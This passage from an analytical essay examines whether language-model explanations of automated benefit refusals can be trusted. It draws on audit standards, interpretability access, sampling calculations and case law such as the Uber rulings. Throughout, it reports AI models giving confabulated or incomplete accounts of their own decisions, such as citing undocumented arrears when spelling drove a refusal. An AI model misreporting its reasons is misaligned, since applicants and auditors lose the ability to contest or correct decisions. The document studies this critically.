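Failing to find a forbidden factor is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose spelling influenced 100 of 200 refusals, and a method detects that influence in a quarter of the cases where it exists and never reports it where it doesn't. The method finds 25 cases and reports nothing in the other 175, but spelling influenced 75 of those too. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability that spelling influenced a given refusal only from 50% to 43%. The quarter comes from the share of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues insight, which is not a measured detection rate. They similarly conclude that a safety check that finds no problems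 could justify only "a very modest update", because the method might well have missed them.

Evidence from inside the model is most useful when rerunning the model on a corrected letter can't settle the matter, either because nobody knows which factor to test or because the case depends on what the model inferred from the spelling.

### Access to the weights

A city can rerun a file through an online service, but nearly all the methods described here require access to the model's internals.

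| Method | Claim it can support | Access the city needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning an altered file | This part of the input changes the result | Inputs and outputs |
| Probe | The information is present | Permission to read activations |
| Learned features | The information fits a recognisable label | Activations from large amounts of text, to train a second network |
| Intervention | The information affects the result | Permission to change activations during a run |
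| Attribution graph | This is a possible path from input to output | The weights and a trained replacement model |
| Natural language autoencoder | The activations may represent this idea | The weights, to copy and retrain the model |

With a closed model, the supplier keeps the weights and the customer normally receives only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The research on Claude described above was possible because Anthropic's own staff did it. A city that uses a closed model would have to ask the supplier to investigate its own product, or negotiate for an independent expert to work on the supplier's computers. The expert would need to choose the tests and run them on the version that decided the case, but wouldn't need to take away a copy of the weights. Contract clauses like Canada's right to test proprietary software could support such a request if "access" covers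 activations and not just the ordinary user interface.

A model with published weights avoids this dependence. The city can store the exact model version, each case file, the instructions and the settings for random draws, then recompute the activations when someone contests a decision. Free tools also exist for some of these models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and an online demonstration of an improved technique for reading the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. These tools are made for particular models, so a city that retrains its model on old benefit decisions would have to check whether they still work and might have to train new ones.

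Even with access to the model's internal workings, a city would need trained staff to analyze them. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, an analyst usually gets the overall picture from a graph within one to two hours, and follow-up tests take more time. At 90 minutes each, tracing the 2,000 badly spelled applications that the city receives in a year would take 3,000 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. If a quarter of the traces gave insight, the city would learn something about 500 of them. Ameisen and colleagues add that training the replacement model is a considerable initial expense. It would therefore be more sensible for a city to trace only a few contested refusals, or to share the cost with other cities that use the same model.

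## What an auditor would accept as evidence

A city that can trace only a few refusals needs another way to judge the thousands of others. Financial auditors have a similar problem because they give an opinion on a company's accounts without checking every invoice. The profession's written rules define what counts as evidence and limit how far an auditor may rely on what people in the company say.

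### Inquiry and corroboration

The main international rule on audit evidence is ISA 500, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that many countries adopt with small changes. The New Zealand edition, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), requires auditors to design their work to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning how relevant and reliable it is. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

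Auditors make enquiries throughout an audit, seeking information from knowledgeable people inside or outside the organisation. The answers can reveal an error, but "enquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that the accounts are free of material misstatements. Enquiry alone is also usually not enough to show that a control (a routine check that prevents or catches errors) works.

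ISA 500 covers audits of financial statements, so it doesn't bind an auditor of rent grants, but its reasoning still applies. Asking a language model why it refused an application counts as inquiry. The refusal letter is a document, but as evidence of the model's reasons it is only a written answer to the same question. The auditor would have something to investigate if the model replied that it marked the applicant down for spelling, but would learn very little from a reply that the arrears are not documented. Asking 500 times would increase the quantity of that evidence without improving its quality.

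The auditor therefore has to corroborate the answer with other evidence. Inspection, which means examining records, would cover the case file, the model's instructions and any stored chain of thought. It could show that the landlord's reminder was in the file and that the letter cites a real rule, but not that the rule caused the refusal.

Reperformance goes further, because the auditor independently repeats a procedure the organisation carried out. If the auditor runs the original file again and gets another refusal, that suggests the system is consistent but does not show why it refused. The auditor also has to run altered files, as in the tests of self-explanations described earlier.

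In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether the city's safeguards work. Suppose the city requires staff to correct and rerun every badly spelled application that was refused. The auditor would decide in advance what counts as a deviation, such as a missing second run or a changed result that nobody followed up, and look for deviations in a sample of files. If the safeguard is a clerk who reads each letter before it goes out, the auditor could slip in 20 letters with false reasons and count how many the clerk stops. But a clerk can only catch reasons that conflict with the file, and "the arrears are not documented" doesn't obviously conflict with a file that contains a photographed reminder.

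ISA 500 also covers the relevance of evidence. An auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its books will not find them by testing the recorded debts, and should look at later payments and unpaid invoices instead. Similarly, an auditor who tests only the reasons given in the letters may find that some are false, but will not find a cause that the letters omit, such as the spelling.

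### Where a model differs from a manager

ISA 500 assumes that the person answering an auditor's questions knows something about the matter. A manager may remember last month's decision, but a model questioned two weeks later has only the transcript. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models named a secret choice they had never made.

The standard treats a written record made at the time of a meeting as more reliable than a later oral account. That makes sense for people, whose memories fade and who may later have a reason to change their story. But the date of a model's letter adds little to its reliability, whether in an audit or in court.

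Auditors may have little to check managers' stated intentions against, so ISA 500 suggests looking at whether the managers have carried out such intentions in the past. A model's comparable track record is how well its explanations predict its other decisions. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved observers' predictions but left most of the errors in place, and an auditor would be unlikely to accept a manager's word on a similar record.

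Auditors can also ask the people in charge to confirm oral answers in writing. This gives those people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't have that effect on a model.

The model is easier to audit than a manager in one respect, because the auditor can rerun the original decision if the city has kept the version of the model that made it. ISA 500 notes that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a while, so auditors may have to ask an organisation to keep it.

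The city might offer the supplier's study of the model's explanations instead. ISA 500 requires auditors who use the work of an organisation's expert to evaluate, as far as necessary, the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. A supplier is probably competent to test its model, but its interest in keeping the contract may make it less objective.

A proposed revision of the standard would make some of this more explicit. IAASB (2026) published it in August and is taking comments until 15 December 2026. According to an Australian consultation paper, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), information would become audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it, so a refusal letter would not be evidence until an auditor had tested it. Auditors would judge reliability by attributes such as accuracy, completeness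 and authenticity. Authenticity here concerns whether a document is genuine, so an auditor would consider an unaltered letter authentic even if it gave a false reason, although a court might not regard the reason as authentic.

The proposals also discuss whether new technologies make automated controls less consistent. Ordinary software treats the same input the same way, so a single test can reveal a lot, but a language model that draws its words at random may treat the same input differently each time. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. They would apply about 18 months after approval at the earliest, so probably not before 2029.

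### Public audits of algorithms

The national government auditors, known as supreme audit institutions, of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning, with a catalogue for auditors to work from. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* says that models tend to be part of larger computer systems, so auditors also need the methods of ordinary IT audits. In the rent case, a program that passes the model the wrong income figure would cause wrong refusals even if the model worked well.

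In *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the UK National Audit Office reported that it was not coming across many machine-learning models in public decision-making, though it expected more, so it had little practice to draw on. Language models became a concern later. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, a 2025 article, proposes a framework for supreme audit institutions that covers generative AI, to address a gap it identifies in existing audit processes.

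The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented an audit framework and concluded that citizens must be able to understand how the government uses algorithms and how these work, and must know where they can ask questions and object. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the Court then tested nine algorithms in use against a set of basic requirements, and six failed. The nine ranged from a program that sends traffic fines to the right address to systems that partly automate decisions, for instance on housing benefits.

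Six failures out of nine is a poor result, but it doesn't measure how often such systems give people wrong reasons, because the requirements cover much more than explanations. The Court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

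A more basic problem is that an auditor can only draw a sample from a list, so a system that nobody has listed will not be tested. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 government organisations told the Court about 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the public Algorithm Register. Many of the rest were experiments (167 of the 433), which partly excuses their absence. For more than half of the 433 systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

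### Standards bodies and bank supervisors

NIST (2021), the US standards institute, proposed four principles for explainable AI:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- **Meaningful:** the individual user can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output.
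- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

Machine-learning researchers call explanation accuracy "faithfulness." The rent refusal is meaningful in NIST's sense but not accurate. Because NIST lists accuracy separately, an auditor who uses these principles can't count a clear letter as proof that its explanation is accurate. The last principle would also help the applicant, since a model with low confidence about photographed reminders should leave them to a clerk.

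Financial supervisors use a looser definition. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025) defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant challenge for banks and their regulators. A plausible but false account could seem to satisfy that definition. In *Explainability of an AI system*, the Swiss banking law centre CDBF reads the Institute's paper more strictly, as requiring that one be able to explain how the system works and why it produced the result.

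On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get things changed. A city could copy this recommendation directly. Many public bodies could find an independent reviewer, but fewer could find one who also understands language models and can stop a launch.

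The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This works for credit because the bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, but it works badly for explanations. No later event shows whether undocumented arrears were the real reason for a refusal, so the city has to produce that evidence itself by rerunning files. Where reviewers can't usefully assess a model's theory, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. It recommends validating purchased models too, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

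The guidance does not formally cover language models, since a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It is also not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

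Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. OCC (2026) sets out a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework covers testing, auditability and independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The questions and documents support what auditors call inquiry and inspection, but examiners would still need reperformance to find out whether a model's explanations are faithful.

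### How many decisions to test

An auditor who reruns files has to decide how many. Suppose the auditor draws refusals at random and tests whether each letter gives the real reason. If a share p of all the letters would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen letters all pass is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of letters fail, the chance that all 59 letters in a sample pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 letters, it is 5.1%. So 59 is the smallest sample that, if every letter passes, lets the auditor be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 letters with no failures, and for 0.1%, 2,995.

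The 95% confidence describes how reliable the method is. An auditor who used it on systems with a failure rate of 5% or more would wrongly clear fewer than one in twenty of them. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular system fails less than 5% of the time, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

| True failure rate | Chance that 59 letters all pass | Chance that 299 letters all pass |
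|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 22% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | practically none |

A system with a true failure rate of 1%, well below the 5% limit, would still fail this test 45% of the time, because the sample of 59 would contain at least one bad letter. The auditor could instead allow one failure in a larger sample, which takes 93 letters for the same limit. But the auditor has to choose the plan beforehand, because testing more letters after a failure until the results look acceptable would make the stated confidence false.

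The calculation assumes that the test detects every unfaithful letter. If it detects only half, 59 passes show only that detectable failures are below 5%, so the true rate could be almost 10%. The auditor would then need 119 passes to support the original claim. No sample size can make up for a test that never varies the spelling. The test also has to allow for the model's random draws. If the auditor runs each file 50 times in each of three versions (original, corrected and respaced), 59 letters take 8,850 runs, which is not much work for a computer.

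The sample must also be random and come from real cases, not from a supplier's demonstration files or files the city picked because they were complete. Even a random sample can miss a problem that affects few people. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 80 of 20,000 applicants because of their spelling. If the city refused 8,000 applications in all, those 80 are 1% of the refusals, and a random sample of 59 would miss them all 55% of the time. If 800 of the refused applications were badly spelled, the 80 are 10% of that group, and a random sample of 59 letters from that group would miss them all only about 0.2% of the time. But the auditor would have to suspect that spelling affected the decisions before choosing to sample that group.

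Finally, the result applies only while the model and its instructions stay the same. An update by the supplier could change how the model treats spelling without anyone at the city noticing. ISA 500 lets auditors use evidence from earlier audits only if they have checked that it is still relevant and reliable. For a language model, that probably means a new sample after each update. The calculation also can't determine whether 5% or 1% is low enough, which depends on how much a wrong reason harms the people who receive it.

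### One applicant's reasons

An audit gives the city council assurance about the system as a whole, but an applicant wants to know why the city refused one application. The system could pass its audit even if that applicant's letter gave false reasons. Across 8,000 refusals, a failure rate just under 5% would mean almost 400 such letters, and a rate just under 1% would mean almost 80.

The overall rate may also be weak evidence about a particular applicant. If the city refused a badly spelled application and defended the refusal by pointing out that 99% of its letters are accurate, that figure would be based mostly on applicants whose spelling was fine, and the rate for those who spell badly could be lower.

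If a system passes its audit, a judge might reasonably presume that its letters give the real reasons for its decisions, much as courts presume this of officials. The applicant should then be able to rebut that presumption with evidence from the file. The GDPR gives each person the right to know the principles "actually applied", however well the system does on average.

The auditor should also receive evidence from single cases. If the corrected letter gets the grant in repeated runs, that result conflicts with the clean sample. ISA 500 requires auditors to work out what further procedures would resolve such a conflict. The obvious next step would be a new sample of refusals, taken only from badly spelled applications.

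## How an explanation rule can be met on paper only

A city will order such a sample only if it wants to know whether its letters give the real reasons. If it only wants to comply with an explanation rule, it has easier options, several of which require no false statements. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) cites Edwards and Veale's warning that the search for a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which an organisation appears to comply but the person gets nothing of value.

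### Reasons that are too general or fit too well

The city could describe its system instead of the case. "We assess applications against the published criteria with the help of AI" helps no applicant, because it is equally true of all 20,000 applications the city receives. The ride-hailing company Uber gave some drivers little more than this. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Three of them got messages with no details of the alleged fraud. Uber refused to tell them more, citing trade secrets, but the court held that it owed them meaningful information about the automated decision.

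The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment has since made general descriptions riskier in the European Union, because a firm must explain the principles it actually applied. An Austrian court followed the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). It is still unsettled how specific an explanation must be. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation partly on the boundary between general and specific explanations (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

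A specific reason can be just as empty if a language model writes it to fit the rule, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants. An explanation rule may even encourage this. If every letter has to name the principal factors, the supplier will probably instruct the model to name some, and the model will do so whether or not they affected the decision.

Such letters can also omit required grounds even when the decision is right. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, gave six language models 904 prompts that asked them to apply written rules to a case and justify the result. The rules came from public policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications. In one example, a model correctly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline, which a valid waiver had excused, when the actual ground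 was that the claim wasn't covered. Telling the models to address every condition and rule lowered the share of incomplete justifications by only one to two percentage points. The standard is strict, since a justification that skips a required ground counts as incomplete even if it is enough to prove the decision.

### A human who only signs

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid it by adding a person at the end. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require more than "a token review", as Rijo notes. Zwenne (2022), a law professor at Leiden, quotes another passage, under which a system's recommendation falls outside the rule if a human reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

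Uber relied on such reviewers in the 2023 case. It told the court that software flagged possible fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its protocols required them to examine facts beyond what the software provided. But Uber could not explain how these employees had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, Uber had not shown that the manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview is better evidence of that involvement than a signature, although an employee could interview drivers and still follow the software every time.

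The far larger penalty of August 2026 concerned decisions that no human reviewed. The Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros because, between 2018 and 2022, its systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, cites "the complete absence of human intervention" as the reason. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

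Uber disputes this account. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that, according to the company, its policies include human reviews and it never automated permanent removals. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the findings stand, they show that a policy of human review is weak evidence that a human reviewed a particular case.

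Article 22 also applies to public bodies, although a statute can authorise them to automate decisions. A city might have clerks examine only the files that software selects. Legal advice on tax returns handled this way, published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, treats a fully automated assessment as a decision with legal effect under Article 22, even though staff check other returns by hand. By the same reasoning, if clerks examined 500 of the city's 8,000 refusals, the other 7,500 would still be automated decisions.

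Even when a clerk sees every file, it can be hard to tell whether the clerk is really reviewing them. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's draft guidance from 2025 would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted. Suppose a clerk overrules 3 of 2,000 recommended refusals. Either the model is nearly always right or the clerk isn't checking the files. If the clerk got through all 2,000 in 20 hours, or 36 seconds each, the second explanation is more likely.

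### Calling the system an adviser

An organisation can also describe its system as advisory, which places it outside rules that cover only automated decisions. In the United Kingdom, applicants do not have the rights in Article 22C if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, although the public authority remains legally responsible for it, as Huq points out.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disregarded this label in its 2023 ruling on Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa produced scores that other companies used to decide whether to lend. As Rijo explains, the court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the city's clerks nearly always follow the model's recommendation on the rent grant, that recommendation could count as the decision, whatever it is called in the contract. The Canadian directive avoids the problem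 by covering advisory systems too.

A change to EU law could weaken the incentive to use such labels. According to PPC Land, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Organisations that can lawfully automate would have less reason to pretend that a human decided, but people would also have less protection against automated decisions.

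### Choosing the method and the version

Explanation methods give different results, so an organisation can compare several and publish the result that suits it. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction of a person's income. One method gave the most influence to the first of 12 features and another to the ninth. In a German credit-risk dataset that describes each person by 20 features, they also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person, using a common type of model. All of them would be true, and the lender could choose the least embarrassing one.

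This evidence comes from experiments, not from a known case in which a public body picked its method this way. Organisations can also manipulate explanations to hide a factor that influenced a decision.

A city may also test one version of a model and then use another, even unintentionally, if the supplier makes a routine update. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change, because a refusal letter is unlikely to state which version decided the case. Even models from the same family can differ greatly. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 48.8% of the correct decisions by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had incomplete justifications, compared with 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version. If a supplier demonstrated the larger model but delivered the cheaper one, the original test results would not apply to the model deciding cases.

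Comparing the two versions' decisions wouldn't rule this out. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet the attribution scores differed even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A new version of the city's model could likewise refuse almost the same people for different reasons.

### The argument from opposed interests

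Bordt and colleagues think these problems are unavoidable when the two sides want different things. Engineers fixing their own model want a correct explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the customer can't use against it. The researchers call such situations adversarial. They discuss attribution scores and counterfactuals for data with named fields, not the self-explanations of language models, but most of their argument carries over:

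1. An explanation helps people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time only if it is correct.
2. An organisation that has refused somebody something has an interest in an explanation that nobody can contest.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so several explanations are plausible and no test can pick out the correct one.
4. The organisation chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and can therefore choose among these explanations.
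5. Anyone with enough access to check an explanation could test the decisions directly and wouldn't need the explanation.

They conclude that explanations produced after the decision cannot achieve what the law wants from them in adversarial situations.

Correctness is at least as necessary for a public body as for a bank, because a tenant who is refused a rent grant can't apply to another city for one the way a refused borrower can try another bank.

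The city's conflict of interest is weaker, because it makes no profit from refusing someone who qualifies, has to follow the law and, in England, owes the court candour. But grants and lost appeals cost money, and the officials who bought the system will want it to look successful. The supplier has a commercial interest in keeping the contract. Bordt and colleagues also observe that people have more reason to explain themselves honestly when they will deal with each other again than in a single exchange. The city sends thousands of letters, but each applicant sees only one, so the city risks its reputation only if somebody compares them.

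The claim that no single true reason exists is convincing when someone asks how much each feature contributed, because the answer depends on the method, but it is too strong for simpler questions that have a definite answer. For example, anyone with access to the model can find out whether it grants the application more often with the spelling corrected by running both versions enough times. The city could still choose which true answers to mention.

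A public body is as free as a bank to choose its explanations, but its supplier will often choose for it, and the public body may not understand the alternatives. The last premise holds for an auditor who can run the model, but not for the applicant, who has no access to it and relies on the letter.

For public bodies, then, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Bordt and colleagues draw. It is a good reason not to let the city or its supplier alone decide what counts as an explanation, but a weaker reason to abandon explanations, because a city can have honest motives and outsiders can check some of its statements.

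### Who would notice

An applicant will struggle to notice a false reason, and many people don't know their rights. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to PPC Land. The Uber fine began with a joint complaint from 171 French drivers, made through a human rights organisation. The CNIL received it in 2020, six years before the fine.

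A city might ask another language model to check the letters. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 evaluators, 15 of them language models, on justifications for correct decisions. They measured how often each evaluator rated a complete justification above an incomplete one, so guessing would score 50%. The best scored 57.26%, even though the language models had been told what a complete justification must contain. The language models did better when the sample included wrong decisions, with a top score of 70.54%. This suggests that they were partly detecting wrong decisions rather than gaps in the justifications.

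One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, detected only 10.45% of the incomplete justifications while passing 98.39% of the complete ones. Suppose the city has 1,000 correct refusals and 400 of the letters are incomplete. This judge would flag about 42 of the incomplete letters and about 10 of the complete ones. The city could report that its automated check had approved 95% of the letters, but about 358 incomplete ones would still go out.

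A smaller model that the researchers trained for this task reached 69.24%, but at the threshold they used, it caught only about a third of the incomplete justifications. A narrower question can produce better results. In Arunkumar V's study, the best judge was very accurate when asked whether acting on an explanation would get the person approved. But both studies examined what the explanations stated, and neither tested what caused a model's own decision. A letter could therefore include every ground the rules require and still omit the spelling, even if it affected the decision.

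People who receive an explanation may also become less likely to look for errors. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none. All answers were on a seven-point scale:

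| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected. This may be good when the explanation is true, because it can spare people a hopeless appeal. But the participants could not check what they read, so a well-written false explanation would probably have had a similar effect. Their intention to appeal also stayed above the middle of the scale. People who have really lost their rent money might react differently from people imagining a court case.

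Even a small fall in appeals matters if appeals are how errors are found. Suppose 400 of the city's 8,000 refusal letters give false reasons, and 5% of the applicants who receive those 400 letters appeal. If more convincing letters cut that rate to 4%, the appeals that could expose the problem fall from 20 to 16. The city might take the decline as a sign that its decisions had improved.

### Gaming and confabulation

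An applicant who receives a false reason can't tell whether anybody intended it. If the city had compared four explanation methods and kept the one that led to the fewest appeals, the deception would be deliberate, and emails or test reports would probably show it. In the original rent case, nobody meant to mislead the applicant. The model produced a reason that fitted the rules, and the city believed it.

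Many real cases probably fall between these two. If staff compare sample letters from three suppliers and choose the supplier whose letters are most convincing, they unintentionally favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. Officials may also avoid testing whether spelling affects decisions because a bad result would force them to act. Nobody has invented a reason in either case, but that doesn't help the applicants.

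Whether a false explanation is deliberate or confabulated matters mostly for the remedy. Fines and discipline can deter officials who choose explanations strategically, but they can't make a language model's explanations of its own decisions more accurate. Rerunning case files with altered facts can expose a false reason whether or not anyone planned it. A city that investigates only when it suspects dishonesty would miss confabulation, which may well be more common.

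### What a paper record is still good for

Defenders of explanation duties can reply that even imperfect duties create records that courts can use against the organisation that made them. Uber's protocols required staff to examine more than the software's flag, so the Amsterdam court could compare what staff had done with what the protocols required. Uber lost because it had no evidence that staff had followed the protocols. The humanities grantees also won with the help of documents that officials had never meant to show them.

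A refusal letter can work in the same way. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a system to ignore its explanations and test the decisions. But a stated reason gives the examiner a place to start and makes it harder for the city to give a different reason later. If the letter cites undocumented arrears, an expert can add a bank statement to the file and see whether the model still refuses. If it does, the stated reason was at best incomplete, and an English court following Ermakov would be reluctant to let the city replace it.

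This reply works only if the record contains more than the explanation. A judge who sees only a stack of fluent letters has nothing to check them against, and may even come to believe that the city considered each case carefully. A rule that requires only an explanation also lets the city throw away the case file, the model version and any record of what the clerk changed. Without these, nobody can test whether the letter was true.

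## Possible standards compared

The letter refusing the rent grant would probably satisfy a rule that asks only for an explanation. Lawmakers who want more can choose among several stricter standards. The case for a stricter one starts from an argument against relying on the model's own account:

1. An explanation condition exists to reveal the real grounds for a decision.
2. Self-explanations do not reliably state the real grounds.
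3. People who read a self-explanation can't tell whether it states them.

If all this is true, a self-explanation can't satisfy the condition by itself. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Whether people need the real grounds

Some scholars think people need a good justification more than a causal account. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, gives the example of a refused loan. A lender may refuse because it expects to lose money, and the applicant has no use for the mathematics behind that expectation. A brain scan of the loan officer might show which region led to the refusal, but that would be a cause, neither a good nor a bad reason. Gillis and Simons also want justification to guide the law, and want it to focus more on whole systems and less on technical explanations for individuals.

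*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) bases a similar view on the philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. American appeal judges usually review the reasons a trial judge gave and don't ask what drove the judge. On this view, the city owes the rent applicant a good reason for the refusal. "A photograph does not prove a debt" might be one, whatever led the model to refuse.

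Babic and Cohen (2023), two of the same scholars, had already published a strong reply to this use of justification in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They imagine a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a proper ground, but the judge never uses it against white defendants. The pattern of sentences is discriminatory even though each one has an acceptable justification.

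They add that people use reasons to plan. A pilot following another needs to know whether the lead pilot slowed because of cloud or because the gap between them had grown. A respectable but false answer could cause a crash the next time they fly into cloud. The rent applicant faces a milder version of this problem when deciding what to change before applying again.

An honest justification would avoid some of these faults. In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, a clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a school certificate, and tells a prisoner who was refused that not having one was the reason. Babic and Cohen think it would be better to admit that nobody knows why the judge refused, and to say that the decision is defensible on several grounds. The city could similarly write, "We do not know why the model refused your application, but our rules support a refusal,"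 though few cities would want to.

Even Hadfield thinks people want to know that a decision was not random or based on illegitimate factors. A justification alone can't show either. An explanation must therefore reveal whether an irrelevant or unlawful factor decided the case, though it needn't describe everything that influenced the model.

### Whether readers can rely on the model's account

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped observers predict the decisions of every model tested, and helped slightly more than other models' explanations did. This is the best evidence for self-explanations, but even the most helpful ones left about two-thirds of the observers' errors in place, which is too many for a letter that may be an applicant's only evidence. The researchers also leave open whether their results hold when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. A supplier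 may create such an incentive by training a model to cite a published rule in every refusal.

Readers can sometimes recognise a false explanation without access to the model, as with ChatGPT's rationale about the plastics industry. They may also be able to detect one by comparing letters. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a complicated model to reject two applicants and explains each rejection with a simple rule fitted to that applicant. Each rule would have admitted the other applicant, so if the two compared letters, they would discover that the school had not applied these rules to everyone.

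Most applicants never get the chance to compare letters, and comparing them can expose a false explanation but can't confirm a true one. A model's stated confidence may help, since Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that explanations were more informative when stated confidence was higher. This was only a correlation, so a letter that reports high confidence can still be wrong.

The argument holds for an applicant who has only one letter, but an auditor who can run the model is better able to check the model's explanation of its own decision. Such an explanation is therefore best treated as a claim that somebody still has to test.

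### Six standards

The following standards range from no test at all to a design that removes the decision from the model:

- **Intelligible reasons:** the applicant can understand the reasons, and they address the main points in dispute.
- **Binding reasons:** the city records its reasons before the decision, and the same reasons lead to the same result in every case that is alike in the relevant respects.
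- **Predictive explanations:** an observer who has read the explanations can predict the model's decisions on related cases to a level set in advance.
- **Tested grounds:** the result changes when somebody alters the grounds the letter cites, and stays the same when somebody alters a forbidden factor.
- **Mechanistic confirmation:** experiments on the model's internal states show that the cited grounds contributed to the decision and find no contribution from forbidden factors.
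- **Published rules:** the model only extracts facts from the file, and ordinary software applies published rules to those facts.

When courts judge whether reasons are sufficient, they mostly check whether the reasons are intelligible. Applying this standard requires only the letter and the file, and it adds almost no work because the model writes the letter anyway. The rent refusal would probably pass once the city added a sentence about the photographed reminder. The standard can't reveal the influence of spelling, because it doesn't cover what caused the decision.

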